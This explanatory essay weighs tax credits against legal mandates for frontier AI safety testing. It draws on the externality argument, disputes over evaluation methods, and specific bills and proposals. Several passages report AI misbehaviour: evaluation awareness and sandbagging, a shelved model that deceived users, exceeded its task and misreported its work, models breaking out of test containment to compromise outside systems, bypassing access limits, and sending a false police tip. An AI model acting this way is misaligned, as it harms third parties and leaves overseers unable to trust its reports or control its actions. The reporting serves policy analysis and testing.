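# Tax incentives versus mandates for AI safety testing

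## Why companies test too little and what "no agreed method" means

Safety testing of an AI model is any organised attempt to find out whether the model can or will cause serious harm. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, do much of this testing themselves and largely decide how to do it. A government that wants more testing can pay for it through the tax system or require it by law.

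A tax deduction lowers the income on which a company pays tax. A tax credit is worth more because it lowers the tax bill directly. At a tax rate of 20%, a $100 deduction saves the company $20, while a $100 credit saves it $100. A mandate is a legal duty to test, and companies that do not comply face a penalty or are refused permission to release their systems. Scholars have proposed tax credits for safety work, and a few jurisdictions have begun to put testing requirements into law. Anyone drafting either kind of rule has to define what counts as a test, but developers, outside evaluators and regulators have not yet agreed on a definition.

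### What testing consists of

The simplest tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and let testers compare models. In a capability evaluation, testers try to find out whether a model can do one particular dangerous thing, such as break into a computer network. They often use "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to get into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Alignment tests examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Testers put the model in a situation where it could deceive its user or exceed its instructions, and watch what happens. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model to find its faults, for instance by looking for a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round its safety training. An audit is a formal review of a model or of a company's procedures, carried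 out by staff or outsiders.

Benchmarks and red-teaming have different weaknesses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, notes that red teams can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing, which a benchmark does not allow. But the result depends on who is in the team, how many rounds of attack they get and what tools the model has, so a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

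Testing happens at several stages, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, a computing environment the model is not supposed to be able to leave. When its own staff start to use the model, OpenAI tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely. Once customers have access, it guards against misuse and misbehaviour at scale. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use.

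Outside evaluators also test models, mostly with the developer's permission. Some are contractors who build and run tests, and others are public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested Anthropic's models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine its models and monitoring systems from inside the company. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

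### Who pays for a test and who gains from it

The argument that companies test too little rests on an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. A developer pays for the staff and computing for a test and bears the delay. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. But much of the harm that the test might prevent would fall on other people. For example, someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image may never have used the model that made it.

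A little notation makes the gap easier to see. Let *p* be the chance that a test finds a fault which the developer then fixes. Let *H* be the harm that this fault would have done to the developer, and *X* the harm it would have done to everyone else. Let *C* be the cost of the test and *D* the cost of the delay. A company that looks only to its own accounts will test when

*p* × *H* > *C* + *D*

whereas the public would want the test whenever

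*p* × (*H* + *X*) > *C* + *D*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test and the delay together cost $20 million and the test has a 1% chance of catching a fault. The fault would cost the developer $500 million and other people $4.5 billion. The test is worth $5 million to the developer, so the developer skips it, even though it is worth $50 million to society as a whole.

This is too simple in at least one respect, because delay does not harm the company and the public equally. When customers go to a rival, the company's loss is partly the rival's gain, so the company overestimates society's loss from delay. But users also have to wait for a useful product, and the company bears only the part of that loss it could have charged them for. Which effect is bigger will vary from model to model. For faults that could severely harm outsiders, *X* will probably outweigh both.

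Legal liability could close the gap by making the developer pay for *X*, but it is unclear whether it does so now. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI harms can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread over developers, firms that build applications, firms that deploy them, and users. They conclude only that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to reduce harm. That caution seems right, since nobody has measured how much testing would be enough. The theory predicts that companies will test less than the public would want, but they could still test quite a lot.

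The law professor Arbel (2026) notes in *Catalytic Regulation* that a firm which shares a safety breakthrough bears the cost of developing it while its competitors use it for free. The same should hold for a developer that works out how to measure a risk, since it pays for the research and everyone else can copy the method once it is published. So one would expect companies to underinvest in inventing tests as well as in running them, which may be part of why the methods are still in dispute.

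### Which risks to measure

A fully agreed method would be a test that developers, evaluators and regulators accept as measuring the risk in question. They would know how often it passes a dangerous model and how often it fails a safe one, and there would be a line between acceptable and unacceptable results. AI testing is some way from this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". But the complaint that there is no agreed method combines separate disagreements about which risks to measure, how to measure them and what result should stop a release.

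Companies disagree about which risks to manage. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, a document that sets out how a developer will manage risk as its models improve. Bengio and colleagues reviewed these frameworks in 2026 and found that they differed in the risks they covered. They also had to choose which risks to cover in their own report. The 2025 edition dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability.

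This kind of disagreement is partly about which risks matter most, so better measurement will not settle it. A company could pass every test in one scheme without anyone checking for the risk given top priority in another.

### How to measure them

People who agree that a risk matters can still measure it in incompatible ways, as they did with cyberattacks in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard to run cyber evaluations on models without the released product's safeguards. These evaluations indicate what a model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards. OpenAI's jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra measured how hard it is to bypass them. A model can look alarming on one measure and reassuring on the other. Which measure better represents the risk depends on how far one trusts the safeguards to hold, and people differ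 a lot on that.

It also matters whether testers record a model's best performance or its reliable performance. Bengio and colleagues call AI capability "jagged" because leading systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail at easier ones. Suppose a model averages a 10% success rate on a dangerous task. If the attempts are independent, someone who can try twenty times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The best of many attempts is therefore often the relevant figure for misuse. Rare failures matter more for a model that acts on a user's behalf. If it oversteps its instructions once in 10,000 tasks, it will do so about 100 times in a million, and a test of a few hundred tasks will probably miss the problem.

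Safety scores also may not measure safety. Arbel cites studies which found that results on safety benchmarks correlate heavily with models' general capability. A test of truthfulness, for example, is partly a test of knowledge, so a model that knows more will score better even if no one has made it more honest. A developer can then present ordinary progress as a safety improvement, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that safety work caused the rise, though such benchmarks still have some value because a more knowledgeable model may really give fewer harmful answers.

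A model can also score well on benchmarks and still behave badly in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as the original versions.

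The most awkward difficulty is that models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It undermines alignment tests in particular, because a model may behave well only because it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic ran its Claude Haiku 4.5 model through three staged scenarios in which it could, among other things, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. According to a passage from the company's test report, reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison, the model showed many clear signs in all three scenarios that it recognised the set-up. Anthropic suspected that it often did so without saying so. The company decided not to publish the full results because it did not trust them to represent what the model would do in a real emergency of that kind.

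Experimenters have also observed "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in an evaluation than elsewhere. Evaluation awareness can make a model look better behaved than it is, and sandbagging can make it look less capable, so either can make the model seem safer to release than it is. Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

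### What result should stop a release

Even with an accepted measurement, someone has to set the threshold, and OpenAI's decisions in September 2026 show how much depends on where it is set. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety framework. With suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without step-by-step human direction. No earlier OpenAI model had reached this level. The company strengthened its safeguards and released the model the same month.

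Four weeks later OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, this time because of alignment. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception and would go beyond its task without asking for directions. In a statement carried in *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (Prokerala, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work.

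So OpenAI released a model that could carry out serious cyberattacks, with extra protection, and withheld one that exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done. The distinction can be defended, because safeguards can restrain a customer who wants to misuse a model but are harder to rely on when the model's own account of its actions is unreliable. But this is a judgement that other developers may not share. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes such a split in August, when OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down.

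Inconclusive results are harder still. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. A stricter rule would have required the companies to show first that the models were safe. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed what the company called a starting point for shared safety standards, which suggests that this work is at an early stage.

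No federal law required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1, and no subsidy rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI would quite possibly have made the same decision even if it considered only its own costs. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and gives a false account of its work harms the paying customer, so OpenAI would have borne much of the damage. In the notation above, *H* was large. The pause in August is harder to explain this way, because it followed a finding of possibly critical cyber risk, and the victims of a cyberattack are mostly outsiders. OpenAI may have been concerned about its reputation before an expected stock market listing, about the harm itself, or both. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, and they can't infer much from a single withheld model about how many others a stricter test would have stopped.

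### When the test itself does harm

The inequalities above leave out the harm a test can do to outsiders, which became hard to ignore in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal cyber evaluation, escaped the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to target it.

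Anthropic then searched its own records and found similar cases. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises run with a contractor, Irregular. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed some relevant records, and Anthropic later identified a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

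In October Anthropic disclosed a milder set of problems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) covers a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It submitted the tip on 18 July, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records,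 marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

The public's side of the calculation therefore needs another term, *E*, for the expected harm that the test does to outsiders:

*p* × (*H* + *X*) > *C* + *D* + *E*.

The developer has too little reason to count *X*, which leads to too few tests. It also has too little reason to count *E*, which pushes in the opposite direction and leads to careless tests. *E* is presumably close to zero for most tests, but it grows when testers remove safeguards, give a model powerful tools and make a mistake about containment. Evaluations of the most dangerous capabilities often involve the first two by design.

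Developers can reduce *E*, but doing so can mean less testing or less realistic tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the July disclosures and briefly stopped in-house tests of such models. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for internal evaluations after the October findings. That protects outsiders, but it makes the test less like the ordinary work of a model that normally uses the open web, so the model may recognise the test more easily.

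## The case for tax incentives

If developers do too little safety work because most of the benefit goes to other people, a government can offer to pay part of the cost. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026), by two law professors, develops this idea into a full proposal. It estimates that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety. The paper attributes this gap to the externality described in the first section, since the gravest risks, such as malicious use and loss of human control, fall on the public.

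Regulation could in principle make companies bear those risks. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel think it is largely unavailable in the United States, because policymakers there see AI as a race with China and believe rules would handicap only American companies. They argue that a tax credit avoids this objection because it can make safety research profitable without making capability research (work to extend what models can do) less profitable.

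### Redirecting the next dollar

The lopsided ratio of capability spending to safety spending suggests that a small subsidy could increase safety spending substantially. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on capability and $50 million on safety. Raising the safety budget by half would take another $25 million, which is 0.5% of the capability budget. The ratio doesn't prove that companies spend too little on safety, since the two sums need not be equal.

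Large developers could find that money themselves. Arbel agrees that they have enough, but argues that they need public help because of how they divide it. He compares the credit to the one in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for work on rare diseases. On this view, the credit would influence where a research director sends the next team of engineers or cluster of chips.

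Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cluster costs $100 million to run and would earn the company $130 million if the director used it for a new product. Without a credit, the director will choose safety research only if it is worth more than $130 million to the company. A 25% credit on the running costs of safety research would provide $25 million, lowering that threshold to $105 million. The credit therefore changes the decision for safety projects worth between $105 million and $130 million to the company. The director would still choose the product over a project that mainly protects outsiders and is worth $20 million to the company.

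Supporters of a tax credit often cite OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team that would study severe risks from advanced AI. According to Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later and both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Arbel puts the team's actual share at 1% to 2%.

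The episode shows safety work losing an internal contest for resources and how weakly a public promise can bind a company. The size of the shortfall is less certain. Arbel quotes OpenAI as pledging 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", a fixed amount in 2023, whereas Haykel describes the pledge as a share of the compute budget. If the 1% to 2% is a share of a later and larger total, the shortfall was smaller than it looks. It is also unknown whether a 25% discount would have changed OpenAI's decision.

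Haykel also cites OpenAI's Preparedness Team, which in 2024 reportedly rushed its safety evaluations of GPT-4o so that the company could launch ahead of competitors. An internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own standard for harmful persuasion.

A credit would probably have helped less here, because the pressure came from the launch date. In the notation of the first section, a credit at rate *s* lowers the cost of a test from *C* to (1 − *s*) × *C* but leaves *D*, the cost of delay, unchanged. The test in that section's example was worth $5 million to the developer and cost $20 million, including the delay. If $8 million of this was for the test itself and $12 million for the delay, the developer would still lose $7 million by running the test, even with a credit that refunded its full cost.

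### Credits for developers, credits for buyers, and recapture

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose using the tax code in three ways. Developers would claim a credit for safety research. Consumers would get a tax incentive to buy secure AI products. The government would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work.

Arbel calls the incentive for buyers an "AI Safety Usage Credit". It would go to businesses and individuals that subscribe to a certified AI service, and his example rate is 10% per token. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that companies use to meter the use of a model. At that rate, a business with a $1 million AI bill would save $100,000 by choosing a certified provider. Certification would cover areas such as resistance to hostile inputs and safeguards against autonomous misuse.

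Tax incentives for buyers have the advantage of reaching developers outside the country. Arbel points to American tax breaks for energy-efficient products, which led Korean appliance manufacturers and Japanese carmakers to redesign the products they sold in the United States. A Chinese AI company that wanted American customers would have a similar reason to seek certification. A research credit gives a foreign developer no such reason unless the developer pays American tax.

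An earlier version of the proposal, Eyal and Arbel's 2025 draft *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, was harsher. It listed four mechanisms, including escalating tax penalties for companies that did not comply. Revenue from the penalties would have funded public research on safety. Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, describes surcharges on companies whose systems cause foreseeable harm to critical infrastructure or the public. Companies would also have had to repay earlier tax benefits after a serious safety failure.

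The abstract of the 2026 article keeps the repayment but no longer lists the escalating penalties. Leaving them out fits the argument about China better, since a surcharge burdens American companies much as a fine does. But it may also leave a gap, because a surcharge can reach any company that pays tax, while recapture takes back only what a company has received. If recapture covered only the safety credit, a careless developer could escape it by never claiming the credit. If it also covered the ordinary research credit, which many technology companies claim, the threat would be more serious but would also look more like the omitted penalties.

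Arbel calls the broader approach "catalytic regulation", a set of rewards meant to lead companies to compete on safety. Besides tax credits, he proposes a charter that would give companies that lead on safety priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. Patent rules could let a developer charge competitors a modest royalty for a safety method while requiring it to license the method to all of them. He would also add public honours, such as a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year and a leaderboard of who solves recognised safety problems first.

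The evidence for honours is thinner than Arbel suggests. He cites a US workplace safety scheme, the Voluntary Protection Programs, whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages. But safe workplaces probably join more often, so the scheme may account for only some of the difference. Arbel also argues that companies can't easily fake their way to the top of a leaderboard. That depends on the tests it uses, and he notes that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability.

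### Why missing methods might favour a credit

Supporters of the credit think the lack of agreed tests counts in its favour, because a research credit can pay for effort without requiring a particular result. Legislators have to define which spending qualifies, but not what score a model must reach.

According to Narotzki, the 2025 draft would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, then refine them as the field matures. The categories include alignment research, staff training in secure design, testing against hostile attacks, and interpretability (research into how a model reaches its outputs). Eyal and Arbel concede that precise measures of safety investment do not exist yet, but argue that waiting for perfect ones would favour capability work, which continues in the meantime. Broad categories make it easier for a company to pass off ordinary development as safety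 research, a risk Arbel acknowledges but expects to be small.

The credit could also help produce the missing methods. Arbel thinks that even if Congress had the will to pass a safety law, too little is known to write a full set of standards, though he suggests some candidates, such as red-teaming and using models to audit other models. A credit that required publication would help fill this gap. It would also ease the copying problem described in the first section, because the government would share the inventor's costs and everyone else would get the method.

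Arbel cites as a model the three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959 and let other carmakers use. The example fits his view that good practice can come before regulation and make the rules easier to write, since Volvo made the belt standard nine years before federal law required seat belts in new passenger cars. But it gives little support to the case for tax incentives, because he mentions no subsidy behind Volvo's invention.

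The third argument is that, through liability law, a tax credit could influence even companies that never claim it. Under negligence law, someone who fails to take reasonable care can be liable for the resulting harm, and courts can look at common practice to decide what care is reasonable. Suppose several developers use the credit to develop a test for some cyber risk, publish it and run it routinely. If another developer skips the test and its model causes the kind of damage the test would have caught, the victim can cite the others' practice as evidence of what a careful developer does. This process would be slow, though, and victims would still have to trace the harm to the developer's choices.

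All three arguments work best for the research credit. The buyer credit needs someone to certify that a product is safe, and recapture needs someone to decide that a developer is unsafe, so the lack of testing methods hampers both, much as it would a mandate. Arbel would start with "common sense" requirements for certification and update them once or twice a year. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that credits for companies that meet safety benchmarks make a tax harder to define and enforce, and could lead to gaming. If a certificate relies on a poor test, the government will pay customers to prefer models that do well on it.

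### The 25% credit proposed in 2025

The most concrete version of the research credit came from Americans for Responsible Innovation in March 2025. The plan in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* is a 25% credit for developers' spending on research in eight areas:

- AI security, meaning protection against attacks and unauthorised access
- alignment with human values
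- safety, meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- transparency, including interpretability
- governance, meaning oversight and risk management
- data privacy
- bias and fairness
- collaboration between people and AI

To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on qualifying work than it did the previous year, a condition the group calls "maintenance of effort". It would also have to publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them, and maintain a public safety framework. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme and could consult other agencies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on definitions. The credit would expire after ten years, so Congress would have to review it.

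Haykel's worked example of the plan leaves it unclear how generous the credit would be. An imaginary developer called Matrix has $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying spending, which yields $10 million at a 25% rate. Haykel calls this sum a credit but then describes it as the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, which is a much smaller benefit.

At the federal corporate rate of 21%, Matrix would normally owe $210 million. If $10 million of its income were exempt, it would owe 21% of $990 million, or $207.9 million, and save $2.1 million. A true credit would take the full $10 million off the bill, leaving $200 million to pay. The exemption therefore covers about 5% of the $40 million, and the credit covers 25%. The group's original memo explicitly describes a 25% tax credit, so the larger figure is probably what the group intended, but a bill that copied the example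 would deliver only about a fifth of it. The forum post *Tax incentives for AI safety* sketches an extra deduction of 50% of safety costs, which would save Matrix $4.2 million, but it concludes that the idea seems to have more problems than benefits.

The maintenance-of-effort rule can also be read in two ways. Suppose Matrix spent $39 million the year before. If exceeding that amount unlocks the credit on all qualifying spending, the last $1 million earns Matrix the whole $10 million. If the credit applies only to the increase, Matrix gets $250,000. Haykel applies the rate to the full $40 million in his example, but he also says the rule is meant to reward new investment and not existing spending, which fits the narrower reading better. Under either reading, a company must exceed this year's spending to get the credit next year, so one that reaches a sensible level of safety research and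 stays there would lose the credit.

An ordinary tax credit would do most for developers that already have profitable businesses outside AI. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. The credit would give them nothing now, and at best a saving in some later, profitable year. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are profitable and could benefit immediately.

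Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, transferable or tradeable for companies that operate at a loss. If the credit is refundable, the government pays cash to a company that owes too little tax to use it. A company can sell a transferable credit to another business that does owe tax. Either would solve the problem in principle, but the Treasury would then be sending money to companies that Arbel himself describes as "flush with capital", or subsidising them through whoever buys the credit. That is harder to defend in public than a lower tax bill. The buyer credit has an advantage here because the customer claims it, so the developer doesn't need to be profitable.

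### How much of the money would pay for testing

These proposals would subsidise safety research in general, of which testing is only one part. The 2025 draft covers several kinds of spending, including testing against hostile attacks. None of the eight areas in the Americans for Responsible Innovation plan is specifically for evaluation, though some tests would presumably fit under security, safety or governance. A developer could earn the whole credit with research on privacy and fairness without ever checking whether its model helps people build a biological weapon. It is also unclear whether running an existing test on a new model would count as research.

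The credit's conditions address testing more clearly than its list of eligible expenses does. In the safety framework that Haykel describes, a developer must publicly explain how it plans to evaluate its models as they become more capable. It must also include if-then statements setting out what it will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. A company that claimed the credit would therefore need a testing plan, much as it might under a mandate, but it could avoid this duty by not claiming the credit. The condition would change little for the leading developers because, according to Haykel, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already publish such frameworks.

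Lawmakers could narrow the credit to evaluations, red-teaming and outside audits, but they would then have to define those activities in law. Broad categories let the credit work without agreed methods, but they also allow the money to go to other things. Drafters probably can't avoid this trade-off entirely.

### Prospects in Congress

A tax credit appealed partly because it looked easier to pass than a rule. Axios reported in March 2025 that Americans for Responsible Innovation was pressing Republicans to put its plan into that year's budget reconciliation package, when they had almost no interest in new AI regulation. Reconciliation is a procedure for tax and spending laws. Faivre and Cen explain that it needs only a simple majority, whereas most other bills need a larger one to overcome a filibuster. They add that tax authorities already have systems for collecting, auditing and enforcing,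 so a tax measure can start sooner than a new oversight programme.

Even so, no bill offering a credit for AI safety research appears to have reached Congress by early December 2026, though a clause inside a larger tax bill would be easy to miss. Members have proposed AI tax credits for other purposes. U.S. Congress' *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from February, would give employers a credit for training their staff, worth 30% of the cost up to $2,500 per employee each year, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. Another bill in the tracker includes a 50% credit for cybersecurity training. The AI Grand Challenges Act is closer to the proposals for safety research, but it would offer prizes of at least $1 million rather than tax credits, and safety is only one of many possible subjects.

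Much of the debate about AI and tax has turned to raising money from the industry. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes progressive proposals to tax tokens and the energy that data centres use. In September Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill to tax the largest technology companies and spend the money on workers (Bramwell, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. A new tax break for AI developers would be awkward to propose in that setting.

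The two ideas could be combined, however. Faivre and Cen mention credits for companies that meet safety benchmarks as one possible feature of an AI tax. A company owes a tax on tokens or revenue whether or not it makes a profit, so a credit against that tax would benefit even a developer with large losses. The credit would reward safety work without a cash payment from the Treasury. But supporters could no longer claim that their plan puts no new burden on American companies.

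In April 2026, Arbel argued that politics favoured rewards over rules, describing a "strongly deregulatory federal stance". The political climate has since changed. A governance expert quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) saw bipartisan support for safety requirements, possibly including compulsory independent testing. This weakens the case for a credit as the only thing Congress would pass, but not the argument that a credit could pay for the discovery of better methods. Arbel has never presented incentives as a replacement for stronger powers, and in an essay listed on AI Frontiers' *Yonathan Arbel* page, he argues for a government right to pause AI.

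Arbel also argues that incentives are cheap, have little downside and don't rule out other policies. But they still compete with other policies for money. Faivre and Cen report that Congress allotted up to $10 million for 2026 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works on AI testing. A true 25% credit would give the same amount to Matrix alone.

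## The case for mandatory testing

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the group behind the 25% credit, signed a letter in September asking the Senate's leaders for stronger measures: binding government safety standards for advanced AI and compulsory independent audits of models. The other signatories included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute. Developers had recently promised more openness, but the signatories objected that voluntary promises go only as far as the companies allow.

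A group can consistently support both tax credits and mandates, since a credit can pay for research while a mandate ensures a minimum amount of testing. But the objection to voluntary promises also applies to credits, because a company can choose not to claim them.

### What a mandate can do that a credit can't

A tax credit will mostly attract developers that are already close to testing. A developer that thinks the risks are imaginary will probably carry on as before unless the law requires it to test. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) supports the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argues that legislation is needed to make every company accept them. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, would leave checks for everyday faults, such as unreliable business software,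 to a voluntary market but make checks for catastrophic risks compulsory. In the notation of the first section, *H* is large for everyday faults and *X* is large for catastrophes.

Reaching the reluctant developer matters a great deal if that developer accounts for most of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a fifth has a 5% chance. The total is about 5.4%. A tax credit that halved the risk from the four careful developers would lower it to about 5.2%, while a mandate that halved the risk from the fifth would lower it to about 2.9%. The credit could reduce risk more than the mandate if the careful developers also build much more capable models, because they would then account for more of the risk.

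A mandate also makes rivals wait. In the earlier example, a test worth $5 million to the developer cost $8 million to run and another $12 million in delay. Suppose $9 million of the delay cost comes from customers who would switch to a competitor. If the competitor has to run the same test, most of those customers have nowhere to go, and the total cost falls from $20 million to about $11 million. The developer still wouldn't test voluntarily, but a smaller penalty will now persuade it. If *q* is the chance that the regulator catches a developer that skips the test and *F* is the fine, the developer will test when

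*p* × *H* + *q* × *F* > *C* + *D*.

The expected fine, *q* × *F*, would have to exceed $15 million if the rule applied to just one developer, but only $6 million if it applied to all of them.

Existing state fines are lower than either figure. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* puts the caps in state AI laws at between $1 million and $3 million. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would allow much larger fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). At that rate, a developer sure of getting caught could owe more than $6 million within a week. A law with low fines can still work, because companies also obey laws to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

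The argument about delay is weaker if some rivals can escape the rule. A law that covers every model sold in the United States applies to foreign developers that sell there, but it is harder to enforce against a foreign developer that posts a model online for anyone to download.

A mandate can also attach a consequence to a bad result. A research credit pays the same whether a test is reassuring or alarming, so a developer could claim the credit, find that its model is dangerous and release it anyway. A law can require the developer to fix the fault first, or forbid the release. Not every testing mandate does this. One federal blueprint is built around a compulsory government evaluation before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the evaluator could not block the model, and that the developer could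 release it if the government missed a deadline.

The same critique is relevant to the claim that mandates cost the government little. Under a mandate, developers pay for their own tests, but someone has to check the results. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the blueprint's gate would constrain developers only as far as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the staff and tools to keep up with new models. A mandate costs the government little if officials only read company documents, but it gets more expensive as they do more of the testing themselves. Even then it may be good value, since there are only about five frontier companies to test.

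### Five ways to write a mandate

Legislators can require testing without an agreed method, but they have to choose what the law will specify. It can specify the test, the acceptable outcome, the developer's planning process, or the outside evaluator, or it can require government approval. Each option requires the regulator to know something different, and many laws combine several.

A law that names a specific test is the most demanding kind. Car-safety rules, for example, specify the crash speed, the barrier and the injury measurements allowed on a dummy. To write the equivalent for AI, the regulator would need a fully agreed testing method, which the field still lacks. Legislators can postpone the problem by telling a standards body to write the test later. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes such a plan, under which the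 National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards and update them as risks change, and the government and outside groups would then test models continuously. The plan avoids writing a weak test into a statute, but the institute would still have to find a good one.

If the law instead fixes an acceptable outcome, the developer can choose its own method. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose everyone agrees that a model would bring $100 billion of benefits and that the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. The model is acceptable if the chance of the catastrophe is below 10%. Many people would find that threshold lenient, but the more practical problem is that one competent evaluator might estimate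 the chance at 1% and another at 20%.

Outcome rules work best when officials can observe the outcome, as with factory smoke, but they can't do this for rare disasters. A model with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of causing a catastrophe has a 99% chance of running for ten years without one, so a court might apply the rule only after the damage. The same is true of a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were considering such a duty in September, along with a government power to block certain releases.

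A process mandate requires a company to write its own testing plan, follow it and keep records. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called this approach management-based regulation in a 2003 article of that name. They argued that it suits industries in which companies differ widely and regulators find it hard to measure results, which fairly describes frontier AI. The regulator only has to check that the plan covers the required subjects and that the company followed it. That makes a process mandate the easiest kind to enact while testing methods are in dispute. But an inspector could confirm that a developer ran every test it promised without learning whether any of them was good.

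Legislators can also require developers to hire an outside evaluator. The regulator then has to judge which evaluators are competent and independent, while the evaluators supply the testing methods. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing evaluators instead of putting detailed technical standards into law. The regulator still faces technical questions, because under the July bill an organisation that wants a licence must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and the regulator must find every element of the plan adequate. Judging a proposed method is probably easier than inventing one, and several evaluators can try different methods at once.

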